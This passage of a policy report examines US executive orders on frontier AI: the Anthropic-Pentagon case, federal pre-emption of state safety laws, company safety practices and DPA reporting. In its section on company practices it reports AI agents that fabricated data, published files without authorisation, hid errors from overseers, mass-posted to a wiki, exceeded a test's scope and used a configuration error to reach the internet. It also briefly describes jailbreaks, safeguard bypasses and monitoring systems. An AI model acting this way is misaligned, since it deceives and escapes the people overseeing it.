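Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, thought "manipulate" should mean deliberate subversion or deceit, given the words around it in the statute. She warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would also have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the label.

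Her reading seems more convincing. Every frontier developer trains new versions and most restrict how customers use them, so the majority's reasoning could apply to almost any of them. The department's concern is still legitimate. Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vendor reserves control over lawful military uses. A commander should not have to wonder whether the terms of service permit a plan. But the department could address this by buying another model and telling its contractors to use it on department projects.

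The label also makes refusal cost a company far more than the lost sale. Anthropic's agreement with the department was worth at most $200 million. The company estimated, in evidence the government did not rebut, that reinstating all the measures Lin had blocked would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". The surviving exclusion is narrower, so it should cost less, but other vendors have seen that officials were willing to impose the broader measures.

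### Where the dispute stands

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). In its petition, Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of hostility, according to *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (Bot Mutiny, 2026).

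Full-court rehearings are rare, but Morse (2026) expects one here. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* cites three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that favoured the executive. The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, and the court does not appear to have ruled on the petition by early December.

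The government's appeal against Lin's March injunction is also unresolved, because the appeals court in California paused the appeal until the Washington case ends, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*. For now, civilian agencies can buy Claude, while the Defense Department can keep it out of its own systems and out of contractors' work on those systems.

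## Can an order set aside state AI safety laws?

An executive order cannot override a state law by itself. Order 14365, which Trump signed in December 2025, instead directs federal agencies to work against state AI laws through lawsuits, conditions on grants and new federal standards. A year later, the two state laws that matter most to frontier developers, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, appear intact. The order has had more effect in Colorado, where lawmakers replaced an anti-discrimination law less than three weeks after the Justice Department joined a lawsuit against it.

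### What the states require

Federal model reviews and incident guidance are voluntary, so the main binding US requirements to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents come from state laws.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Who has the main duties | Companies that train a model with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million | Largely the same companies |
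| What they publish | A safety framework, and a report with each new frontier model | Largely the same |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours after determining that one occurred |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

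Both states use the computing threshold from Biden's 2023 order. California also counts the operations used in later fine-tuning, which settles a question BIS left open in its proposed rule.

A safety framework explains how a company checks whether its models could cause a catastrophe, what it will do if they could, and how it protects their weights. California defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Each company writes its own framework, so a vague one may satisfy the law. But the company must follow the framework it publishes, and the state's attorney general can seek a penalty if it doesn't, a power no one has under the September 2026 accord.

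The penalties are small, since a $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of the yearly revenue of any company subject to the main duties. But state attorneys general can still cause developers trouble, and several states elected new ones in November 2026. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) advises companies to assess their exposure in those states and to check that their voluntary commitments are consistent with their duties under state law. A developer would invite questions if its California framework described different controls from those it had promised the White House.

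### Why an order is not enough

The Constitution makes federal law supreme over state law, so a federal law can displace a state one, which is called pre-emption. Congress can expressly pre-empt state law in a statute. Courts can also infer pre-emption if Congress has regulated a subject so fully that it left no room for the states, or if a state law conflicts with a federal one. A conflict exists if a company can't obey both laws, or if the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve.

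Pre-empting state law requires a federal law, and a president's policy isn't one. George W. Bush told state courts to comply with an international court's ruling about Mexican prisoners, but in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) the Supreme Court held that he could not bind Texas without authority from Congress. In *Kansas v. Garcia* (2020), the court said that federal officials' enforcement preferences don't pre-empt state law either.

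An order can sometimes override state law if the president has the power to regulate the subject. The Supreme Court accepted this in 1974 for an order on labour relations in the federal workforce. But no statute gives the president general power over how states regulate AI.

Trump's order does not claim to set aside state laws by itself. In the order, which the White House titled a "national policy framework", Trump says the administration must work with Congress on a national standard, and he tells agencies to act against the most "onerous" state laws until one exists. One of those agencies is the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone, broadcasting and some internet services.

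| Task | Due | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws | 10 January 2026 | Created in January; the department has joined one suit and backed another |
| Commerce Department list of onerous state AI laws | 11 March 2026 | Missed the deadline; no published list known |
| Notice tying broadband money to state AI laws | 11 March 2026 | Missed the deadline; still unpublished in late September |
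| Review of other grants that could carry similar conditions | No date | No public result known |
| FTC statement on when federal law overrides state AI laws | 11 March 2026 | Proposed on 1 July; no final version known |
| FCC proceeding on a federal reporting standard | 90 days after the Commerce list | No sign that it has begun |

Axios reported in April that the missed deadlines were raising doubts about how forcefully the administration could follow through (*Trump's missed AI deadlines*, 2026). The missed deadline for the Commerce list matters most, because the broadband notice and the FCC proceeding both depend on that list.

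The Justice Department now has two AI task forces. The older one's sole job is to challenge state laws. The newer one, formed in November 2026, coordinates criminal and civil enforcement involving AI and is the department's main link to the Super Intelligence Force, according to *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026).

### The suit against Colorado

Colorado's SB 24-205, passed in 2024, was the only state law Trump's order singled out. It required companies that build or use "high-risk" AI, such as systems that help decide who gets a job or a loan, to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The law defined this as treatment or effects that disfavour people because of characteristics such as race. It exempted uses of AI meant to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination".

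Elon Musk's company xAI sued on 9 April 2026, before the law took effect. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* describes six constitutional claims based on free speech, interstate commerce, due process and equal protection. xAI argued that the law would force it to abandon the objective search for truth and promote Colorado's views on subjects like racial justice. It also argued that the exemption wrote discrimination into law.

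The Justice Department joined xAI's side on 24 April, in what LawFuel calls the federal government's first attempt to invalidate a state AI law. Its argument focused on equal protection. Suppose, for example, that a bank scores loan applications with a model that approves white applicants more often than Black applicants. The department argued that a bank afraid of liability would adjust the model until the gap closed, and so would make decisions with race in mind.

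Colorado has a reasonable answer to part of this. The bank might discover that its model relies on a poor measure of credit risk, such as a postcode, and replace it with a better one without setting any racial target. The exemption is harder to defend, because the Supreme Court's 2023 decision against race-conscious university admissions left governments little room to favour people by race to increase diversity.

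No judge has ruled on these arguments. The court let the Justice Department join on the day it asked, and on 27 April Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung granted a request to pause the case. Colorado's attorney general cannot enforce the law over anything that happens before the court decides whether to grant xAI a preliminary injunction, a temporary order blocking the law, or in the 14 days after that decision. xAI has until 28 days after the state finishes writing its detailed rules to ask for the injunction.

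The pause also covers any replacement law passed in the same legislative session. Other companies may benefit from it. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* describes an agreement not to enforce the law against xAI, but Chung's order isn't limited to xAI. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reported that the state would not enforce the law at all until the court ruled. Colorado agreed to the pause, so it is little evidence of the court's view of the law.

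Colorado then changed the law. SB 26-189 passed the House by 57 votes to 6 and the Senate by 34 to 1, and Governor Jared Polis signed it on 14 May. According to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*, the new law drops the "high-risk" category and the heavier governance requirements and focuses on notifying consumers. EPIC, a privacy group that supports state regulation, notes that the new law removes many of the provisions xAI had challenged, which may leave the court with little or nothing to decide.

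The lawsuit probably sped this up but was unlikely to be the only cause. Colorado had already postponed the original law, and Polis had supported a ten-year federal ban on state AI regulation. The lopsided votes also suggest that few legislators in either party wanted to defend the old text.

The case was still open in mid-November, and the only development on the docket since April was a lawyer's withdrawal in October. If xAI continues, it will probably have to rewrite its complaint to challenge the new law.

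### Could a lawsuit reach the safety laws?

The Justice Department joined the Colorado case under the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which lets it intervene in any equal protection case that the attorney general certifies as important to the public. SB 53 and the RAISE Act don't concern race or sex, so the department would need another legal basis to challenge them in court. It does not appear to have challenged either law.

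The order suggests interstate commerce as one ground for challenging state laws. That argument looks weak after *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), in which the Supreme Court upheld a California law on pork even though most of the cost fell on farmers in other states. A challenger usually has to show that a state favours its own businesses, or that the burden on interstate commerce clearly outweighs the local benefit. SB 53 treats Californian companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the same as any others.

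Free speech is a better argument. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court sided with Musk's social network against parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they define and handle categories like hate speech. A developer could argue that a published assessment of catastrophic risk is also an opinion that the state forces it to express. California would reply that it is asking for facts about the safety of a product, which governments often require. The result is hard to predict. The speech rights belong to developers, so the Justice Department would probably need one of them to sue, and at least one, Anthropic, endorsed SB 53 before it passed.

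Federal support doesn't guarantee that a court will block a state law. Minnesota banned AI tools that make realistic nude images of people, with penalties of $500,000 per violation. xAI sued on 27 July 2026, five days before the ban took effect, and the Justice Department filed in support of xAI (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). On 4 September the judge refused to block the ban, mainly because xAI had waited nearly three months to sue. The judge did not discuss whether the ban was constitutional (AI Challenge Watch, *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*). xAI has appealed.

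### Conditions on federal money

The order also tries to discourage state AI laws by withholding federal money. The Broadband Equity, Access and Deployment programme (BEAD) gives states $42 billion to extend internet access, and up to $21 billion of it remains for purposes other than building networks. Trump told the Commerce Department to deny this money to states whose laws are on its list of onerous AI laws, "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law".

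An agency can attach a condition to a grant only if it has authority from Congress, which controls federal spending. Under *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the condition must also be clear before a state accepts the money, relate to the purpose of the programme, and not coerce the state. In that case, the Supreme Court let Congress withhold 5% of highway money from states with a drinking age below 21. In 2012, it ruled that Congress had coerced states by threatening to withhold all of their Medicaid money, which was over a tenth of an average state's budget.

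The main problems with the broadband condition are authority and relevance. Roll Call's *Senators press administration for answers on broadband funds* (2026) lists the uses of the funds that the statute names, including mapping and helping people get online. The statute also allows any use that the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which runs the programme, finds necessary for its goals. That gives the NTIA broad power over what states buy, but much less obviously over their AI laws. The order requires officials to explain how differing state AI laws threaten broadband projects, presumably to prepare for this objection, but a duty to publish a safety framework has very little to do with laying cable.

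Coercion would be harder for a state to prove. California's share of the programme was about $1.86 billion, and in November it accepted about $1.4 billion. If the AI condition puts only the rest at risk, the state could lose roughly $460 million, or less than 0.2% of a yearly budget above $300 billion. A court would probably not find a loss of that size coercive, and it also gives California little reason to repeal SB 53.

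A state might also accept the money but dispute the terms. California did this in November over conditions that affect its net neutrality rules, which stop internet providers from favouring some traffic (Neenan, *California Accepts BEAD Funding, But Disputes Trump White House Conditions*, 2026). Federal officials were not persuaded (Neenan, *NTIA Not Swayed by California Public Utility Letter on BEAD Conditions*, 2026). That dispute isn't about AI, but an AI condition could easily lead to a similar one.

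Trump's order also asks agencies to consider whether other grants could require states not to enforce their AI laws while receiving the money. Each grant programme would raise the same legal questions. The threat has not stopped the states so far. In June, the Associated Press's *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) found that states were increasingly passing AI laws.

### The FTC's theory of deception

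In its July proposal, the FTC argued that an AI company may break the federal law against deceptive business practices if it distorts a model's answers for undisclosed ideological reasons. It added that a state law requiring such distortion is "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". Its example was Colorado's AI Act, which the state had replaced seven weeks earlier.

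This would work only if a company could not obey both governments, or if the state law obstructed the federal one. A company can often avoid the conflict by disclosing what it does. If the bank in the earlier example adjusted its model to comply with state law and told its customers, it would be hard to say that it had deceived them. Arnold & Porter (2026) likewise describes the proposal as aimed at undisclosed objectives.

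The digital rights group EFF (2026) and its allies asked the FTC to withdraw the proposal. They argued that the agency can't pre-empt state AI laws that Congress has left in place, and that the proposal would breach the First Amendment by making the agency a judge of which AI answers are accurate. Their first point seems right for a policy statement, which the FTC uses to tell companies how it reads the law but which doesn't bind courts or states.

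Even if courts accepted the theory, it would have little effect on SB 53 or the RAISE Act, because those laws require developers to publish documents and report incidents and don't require them to change a model's answers.

### A federal reporting standard

The FCC's task is aimed most directly at the safety laws. Trump told its chairman to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. A federal regulation can do that only within the powers Congress gave the agency. The FCC's powers cover communications by wire and radio, and it is not obvious that they extend to AI models.

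The FCC has lost a similar argument before. When it repealed its net neutrality rules, it tried to stop states from writing their own. In *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019), the D.C. Circuit held that the agency lacked authority for such a blanket ban, and California's rules survived. Since 2024, courts have also stopped deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes, which makes a creative claim of power over AI even harder to defend.

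California's SB 53 allows the state's emergency services office to accept a federal law, regulation or guidance document on incident reporting as an alternative to the state's own requirements, if it is at least about as strict. Developers could then choose to follow the federal standard without any need to override state law. The October 2026 guidance from NIST, the NSA and CISA is probably not strict enough, because it lets each company decide how serious an incident must be to require a report.

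## Have the orders changed what companies do?

Frontier developers now test their models for dangerous abilities, publish safety frameworks and sometimes hold back a release. Few did any of this before 2023, but the executive orders are only one possible reason for the change. California and the European Union have passed laws on the same subjects. Customers ask about safety, plaintiffs sue, and models have broken out of test environments. Many people who run these companies also believe their products could be dangerous. Even if a practice began a month after an order, the timing alone doesn't show that the order caused it.

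Better evidence would be a developer adopting a practice it had neglected or resisted, soon after an order called for it, while similar companies the order didn't cover made no change. The evidence would be stronger still if the developer dropped the practice when the order ended. A document from the time that gives the order as the reason would also help, as would a government test that led a company to change a safeguard. Companies' public explanations are some evidence, but a company usually looks better crediting its own principles than pressure from officials.

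Companies also tend to know months ahead that an order is coming, so some of its effects may appear before the president signs it.

### The commitments of July 2023

In July 2023, three months before Biden signed order 14110, the White House secured eight voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The White House said then that it was also developing an executive order, so the companies may have hoped to influence it by showing good faith.

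The companies promised, among other things, to have people inside and outside the company red-team their models, to share information about risks with governments and each other, to protect unreleased model weights, and to publish what their models could and could not do. Eight more companies signed in September 2023, and Apple signed in July 2024. The commitments had no penalties and no system for checking whether companies kept them. Trump's revocation of the 2023 order did not cover them, so they remained in place.

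Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. Two team members separately scored all 16 companies, using only documents the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

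The average company satisfied 53% of the indicators. OpenAI did best with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%), and Apple came last with 13%. Some points were easy to earn. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-made audio and images, though many had no audio or image models.

Weight security had the worst results. Eleven companies, including Meta and Nvidia, got no points for it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each satisfied two of the three indicators, and Amazon and Google, the only others with any points, must have satisfied one each. That makes eight points out of a possible 48, or 17%. The paper gives this average in one place but 22.9% in another, which doesn't fit its company scores.

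A zero means that the authors found no public proof of a company's defences, which doesn't show that its security is poor. Companies have good reasons not to describe their defences in public, and some of the 16 may have described them privately to BIS, whose 2024 survey of developers is confidential.

The study can't show whether the commitments changed anything, because it has no scores from before July 2023 and none for companies that never signed. The seven original signers averaged 69%, and the eight that joined in September averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signers' business practices already fitted the commitments better, in which case those companies would have had the least to change.

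### Where federal testing came from

Only OpenAI and Anthropic got a point for sharing non-public information with the government. They earned it through agreements they signed with the federal AI testing centre in August 2024.

These agreements can reasonably be credited to Biden's order. The Commerce Department announced the centre two days after Biden signed the order, largely to carry out work the order had assigned it. But both companies had already promised in 2023 to let outsiders red-team their models, and Anthropic had let Britain's institute test a model before release in June 2024. They might well have agreed to American testing without an order if someone had set up an office to do it.

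The early tests did find weaknesses. In November 2024, the American and British institutes published their tests of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The American testers got past the built-in safeguards in most cases, using jailbreaks that anyone could find online. Anthropic had released the model a month earlier, and it does not appear to have announced any change in response.

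### What happened after the revocation

If companies had been following these practices because of Biden's order, some of the practices should have weakened after Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025. This could be observed only for a short period, because European rules for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025 and California's safety law took effect five months later. Both gave companies other legal reasons to continue the practices.

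Testing continued after the order was revoked, under voluntary agreements that did not depend on it. The centre also continued, under the name CAISI. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (September 2025) describes the company's continuing work with both governments' testers.

That work produced the best public example of federal testing leading a company to change a safeguard. CAISI found two previously unknown flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can use websites on a person's behalf, and built an attack that got past its protections about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day, according to *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), a summary of the company's post. Anthropic reported in the same month that it had restructured part of its safeguards because of a jailbreak that government testers found.

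Public reporting on safety held up less well. The table compares several 2025 releases with one from 2024, when the order was still in force.

| Model | Release | Public safety report |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | May 2024 | Nearly three months later |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | March 2025, as an experimental version | About three weeks later |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | April 2025 | None; OpenAI said it was not a frontier model |
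| o3 (OpenAI) | April 2025 | Same day |
| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | May 2025 | Same day |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | About six weeks later |

The revocation doesn't clearly explain the late and missing reports, since the longest delay, for GPT-4o, came before it. Biden's order also didn't require companies to publish anything; they reported to the government in confidence. Revoking it could have affected public reports only indirectly, for example by making companies think that the government no longer cared.

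Competition seems at least as good an explanation. In April 2025, OpenAI said it might adjust its safety requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025) links this position to pressure on developers to release models quickly, and reports that critics had accused the company of publishing its safety reports late.

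Two independent scorecards moved in opposite directions between 2024 and 2025. From December 2024, the month before the revocation, to July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's grades rose from C to C+ for Anthropic, from D+ to C for OpenAI, and from D+ to C- for Google DeepMind. The average score on Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Both scorecards changed their indicators between editions, and the transparency index added companies that disclose very little, so neither allows a clean comparison between years. The institute's grades do at least suggest that safety work at the leading developers did not collapse after the revocation.

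The companies' internal safety plans also stayed in place. *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a comparison of the 2025 versions, reports that internal councils at Google DeepMind and OpenAI review high-risk cases. Anthropic published the first such plan in September 2023, a month before Biden's order.

### What federal testers found in 2026

On 5 May 2026, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed testing agreements with CAISI. The centre had already renegotiated its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. Developers can give CAISI versions of their models with some or all of the safeguards removed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. This lets testers see what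 the underlying model can do rather than how often it refuses.

The new agreements came four weeks before Trump signed the June order, so the order did not require them. Officials were probably already drafting it, though, because they had planned a signing ceremony for 21 May. The companies may have preferred to volunteer before the White House decided what to ask for.

The results of this testing are mostly secret. Anthropic and OpenAI have not publicly identified a flaw in Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 that a federal tester found and the company then fixed. Anthropic did add a stricter classifier to Fable 5 under government pressure, but the jailbreak it blocks was found by Amazon.

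In a more specific example, a British government tester seems to have influenced OpenAI, though no American order was involved. OpenAI disclosed that the UK's AI Security Institute told it on 3 August about an evaluation, started on 25 July, in which models from OpenAI and another developer had sometimes gone beyond the scope of the test. OpenAI promised to work with governments and other developers on safer ways to run high-risk tests, including clearer procedures for notifying each other about incidents.

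The American reviews are secret, so the best evidence that the June order works may not be public. Officials could have persuaded several companies to fix serious flaws in 2026 without outsiders finding out.

### Why OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down

The most expensive changes in 2026 were delays to training, which no order called for. In August, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, often while it uses tools such as a web browser. The company also kept its largest planned run on hold.

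OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons: the Hugging Face hack, and early evidence that Astra might reach the "critical" level for cyberattack in the company's safety framework. It does not mention an executive order. The dates fit this account. OpenAI restricted the work of models in its research clusters immediately after the hack. After determining on 7 August that Astra might be critical, it required extra monitoring whenever the model used tools.

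The new monitoring system inspects a model's internal activity at every token and passes anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. If staff can't rule out a serious violation within 30 minutes of an urgent alert, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. A company would be unlikely to use that much extra computing power only to please officials who had not asked for the monitoring.

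OpenAI changed its practices for internal reasons, though it has varied in how much weight it gives the hack. Altman said the hack had forced the company to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In August the company stressed that its new measures were part of a broader tightening of standards and not simply a reaction to the hack, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

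OpenAI seems to have promised rules on disclosing incidents because it was embarrassed. On 4 September, outside researchers reported that the company's agents had written roughly 17,000 posts on a dormant German wiki for software developers. The next day, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed this and promised a framework for reporting misaligned behaviour, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

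OpenAI published the framework on 16 September, along with six more incidents from the previous six months. Wheatley (2026), in *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'*, describes agents that fabricated data, made files public online without authorisation, and concealed errors from the people overseeing them. The framework came out 13 days before the September accord and a month before the federal guidance on incidents, so neither can be the main reason OpenAI published it.

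Four days later OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) explains that a research model had used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that the suspension lasted 11 days and ended on 1 October. By then the company had barred internet access during frontier training.

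On 16 October, federal agencies published their advice to strengthen containment before resuming work. OpenAI had done so two weeks earlier. The advice may have encouraged OpenAI to explain itself publicly a week later, but the company's own framework already gave it reason to.

During the pause, on 28 September, OpenAI also published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to document safety before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning. Ideally the documents would be "safety cases", the structured arguments from evidence that the aviation and nuclear industries use. OpenAI said this was needed because AI had entered a new era. It admitted that it could not yet make such arguments as rigorous as those for aircraft or reactors, and that it was still working on a framework for them. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published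 in November, describes the company's layers of protection from research to release, including sandboxes, alignment tests and close monitoring.

In August, Anthropic argued that its safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. He wanted time to improve the security of Anthropic's weights and the model's alignment. He said that no incident had prompted the delay, and that he would extend it if progress by January was not good enough (ABC News, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026).

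Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff from advancing its models to safety projects, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the company will wait 14 days before using a new model to improve later ones.

Amodei's explanation is plausible but may be incomplete. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) notes that AI safety advocates, once the company's closest allies, had increasingly criticised it. Weeks earlier, the nonprofit METR had found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as the year before. The delay also overlaps with the accord's deadlines for auditors and internal controls, and Anthropic may have wanted time to prepare for them. But the accord doesn't call for a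 halt to training, so it can't explain much of a six-week delay.

### How strong is the case for each practice?

| Practice | Evidence for an effect | Other explanations | Case for an effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing by the federal centre | Biden's order gave the centre its first work; testers found flaws that OpenAI fixed | Earlier promises of outside testing; similar British tests | Moderate |
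| Confidential reports to the government | Companies answered the compulsory survey of January 2024 | Some might have volunteered part of the information | Strong, but for one survey |
| Public safety and incident reports | Little | State and European law; exposure by outsiders | Weak |
| Weight security | Little in public | Companies' own policies; fear of theft | Weak |
| Staged release | OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 at officials' request | Developers staged earlier releases themselves | Strong for official pressure, weak for the June order |

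OpenAI has more or less attributed its public reporting to California and European Union rules. On 28 May 2026, five days before Trump signed the June order, it published a Frontier Governance Framework. OpenAI (2026) said this would explain how its practices fit California's frontier AI law and the European Union's code of practice. The framework covers models that OpenAI identifies using the definitions in those two sources. No federal order since 2023 appears to have had a comparable effect on a developer's published safety documents.

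The effect on weight security is harder to judge because so much of it is secret. Biden's order required companies to describe their protections but not to improve them. Companies may still have fixed weak defences after the 2024 survey because they had to describe them to the government. But the improvements that outsiders can date have other causes. Anthropic tightened security around the weights of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, four months after the revocation, because its own policy required more protection for models that might help people make biological or chemical weapons. Its delay in late 2026 had a similar purpose.

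The June order's framework could still have had some influence. It reportedly keeps models in high-security environments during government review, and officials explained it to companies on 4 August. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced that it required its strictest security for work involving Astra. The company said this was because of Astra's abilities. That is probably right, but OpenAI would have had the framework's terms in mind when designing those controls.

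Companies staged releases long before the orders. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages over nearly nine months in 2019 because it feared misuse, and Anthropic restricted Mythos in April 2026, before the June order. With GPT-5.6, OpenAI staged the release at the government's request and made clear that it did not want such a process to become normal. That is good evidence of government influence, but the influence came from officials' direct requests, not from the order's review.

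### Do the orders only write down what companies already do?

One view is that the orders mostly codify what leading developers already do. CSIS said roughly this about the June order, and there is a lot of evidence for it. In December 2025, six months before that order, which focuses mainly on cyberattacks, OpenAI was already treating each new model as though it could pose a "high" risk and strengthening its layers of safeguards, according to Coulton (2025), in *OpenAI*. The power to halt also has a precedent. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that company policies already set conditions for stopping development when safeguards were inadequate.

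Codifying a habit can still spread it to companies that lack it. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed their testing agreements with CAISI when the White House was putting more weight on safety, almost two years after OpenAI and Anthropic signed theirs. Some of the habits may also have begun as attempts to head off regulation, in which case the government deserves part of the credit for them.

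Government testers also have skills and secret information that companies lack. CAISI found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent that OpenAI's own security staff had missed. Federal involvement therefore seems to improve testing, whether or not it required an order.

Another reply is that written rules keep companies from abandoning good practices. OpenAI, for example, has said it might relax its requirements if a rival's safeguards were weaker. But a rule can prevent this only if companies can't easily drop it, and a developer can leave the June order's review whenever it likes. The reply applies better to the reports Biden made compulsory, though those required companies to disclose information, not to maintain safeguards.

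The leading developers now ask for more government oversight than the orders provide. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for stronger public institutions to evaluate models before release, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants mandatory testing by government agencies or organisations they license. Both companies already accept federal testing, so a legal requirement to do so would change less for them than for competitors that do not.

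## Would the requirements hold up in court?

In April 1952, during the Korean War, Harry Truman ordered the government to seize most of America's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled against him in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Judges still use a test from Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion, which compares the president's action with what Congress has done:

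- If Congress has authorised the action, the president's power is at its greatest and a challenge will usually fail.
- If Congress has neither authorised nor opposed it, the president has to rely on the office's own constitutional powers. Jackson called this a "zone of twilight", and the result is hard to predict.
- If Congress has opposed the action, the president's power is at its "lowest ebb" and the president will usually lose. Truman did, because Congress had set up other procedures for strikes and had declined to add a power of seizure.

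Congress has not passed a statute on federal review of frontier models, so the legal arguments are mostly about how broadly older statutes apply. Courts have settled very few of these arguments.

### Reports under the Defense Production Act

Section 705 of the DPA, as printed in the US Code (2020), lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". This includes requiring any person to provide reports that are necessary or appropriate for administering the Act, and collecting information for studies of whether American industry can support the national defence.

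This wording gives the government a good case for the reports Biden demanded. The Act defines national defence to include homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure, so a model that could hack into power stations is relevant even if the army never buys it. Courts are also lenient about demands for reports. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the Supreme Court held that an agency may demand them if it has authority over the subject, the demand is not too vague and the information is reasonably relevant.

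BIS has surveyed industries under the DPA for decades, and some of those surveys covered more than factory capacity. In 2011 it made telecoms companies describe the foreign-made equipment in their networks, and in January 2024 it began surveying American companies about their use of older types of chips from China. These surveys are helpful precedents for questions about security. But each was a temporary study, whereas the 2024 proposal would have required AI developers to report every quarter for as long as they stayed above the thresholds.

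Critics of the reporting duty, such as the Americans for Prosperity Foundation, objected that Biden was stretching the Defense Production Act (DPA), a Korean War-era law. The DPA exists mainly to help the government get the goods it needs, but a red-teaming result often concerns what a product might help a member of the public do.

Notes in the US Code show that Congress added the sentence on industry studies in 2003. A challenger could argue that Congress would not have added it if the original text already covered surveys, so the government may conduct studies and little else. The government could reply that the word "includes" confirms that studies are one use of a broader power. The government's reading seems better, since Congress left the broad original wording in place.

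The government may have more trouble with another part of section 705, which requires officials to define the scope and purpose of an inquiry before they start it and to make sure that no other agency already has adequate data. The BIS proposal's open-ended category of safety questions is hard to reconcile with a defined scope. The federal testing centre also gets some of the same information now through its agreements with developers, so BIS would have to explain why it needed to ask again.

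The "major questions" doctrine seems less of a threat to the reports. It requires an agency to have clear authority from Congress before it decides something of vast economic or political significance. In *Biden v. Nebraska* (2023), for example, the Supreme Court held that a law letting officials "waive or modify" the rules for student loans did not let them cancel $430 billion of student debt.

BIS expected all respondents together to spend 5,000 hours a year on its AI survey. At $500 an hour, that would cost $2.5 million, and ten times as much work would cost only $25 million. A challenger could instead stress the political importance of AI, but requiring companies to answer questions does not determine how the country will govern AI. The doctrine would matter much more if a president used the DPA to stop developers from releasing models without permission.

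A one-time survey would therefore very probably survive a lawsuit. Quarterly reports on training, security and model weights probably would too, but a court might well strike out the open-ended safety questions.

### Foreign transactions after the tariff ruling

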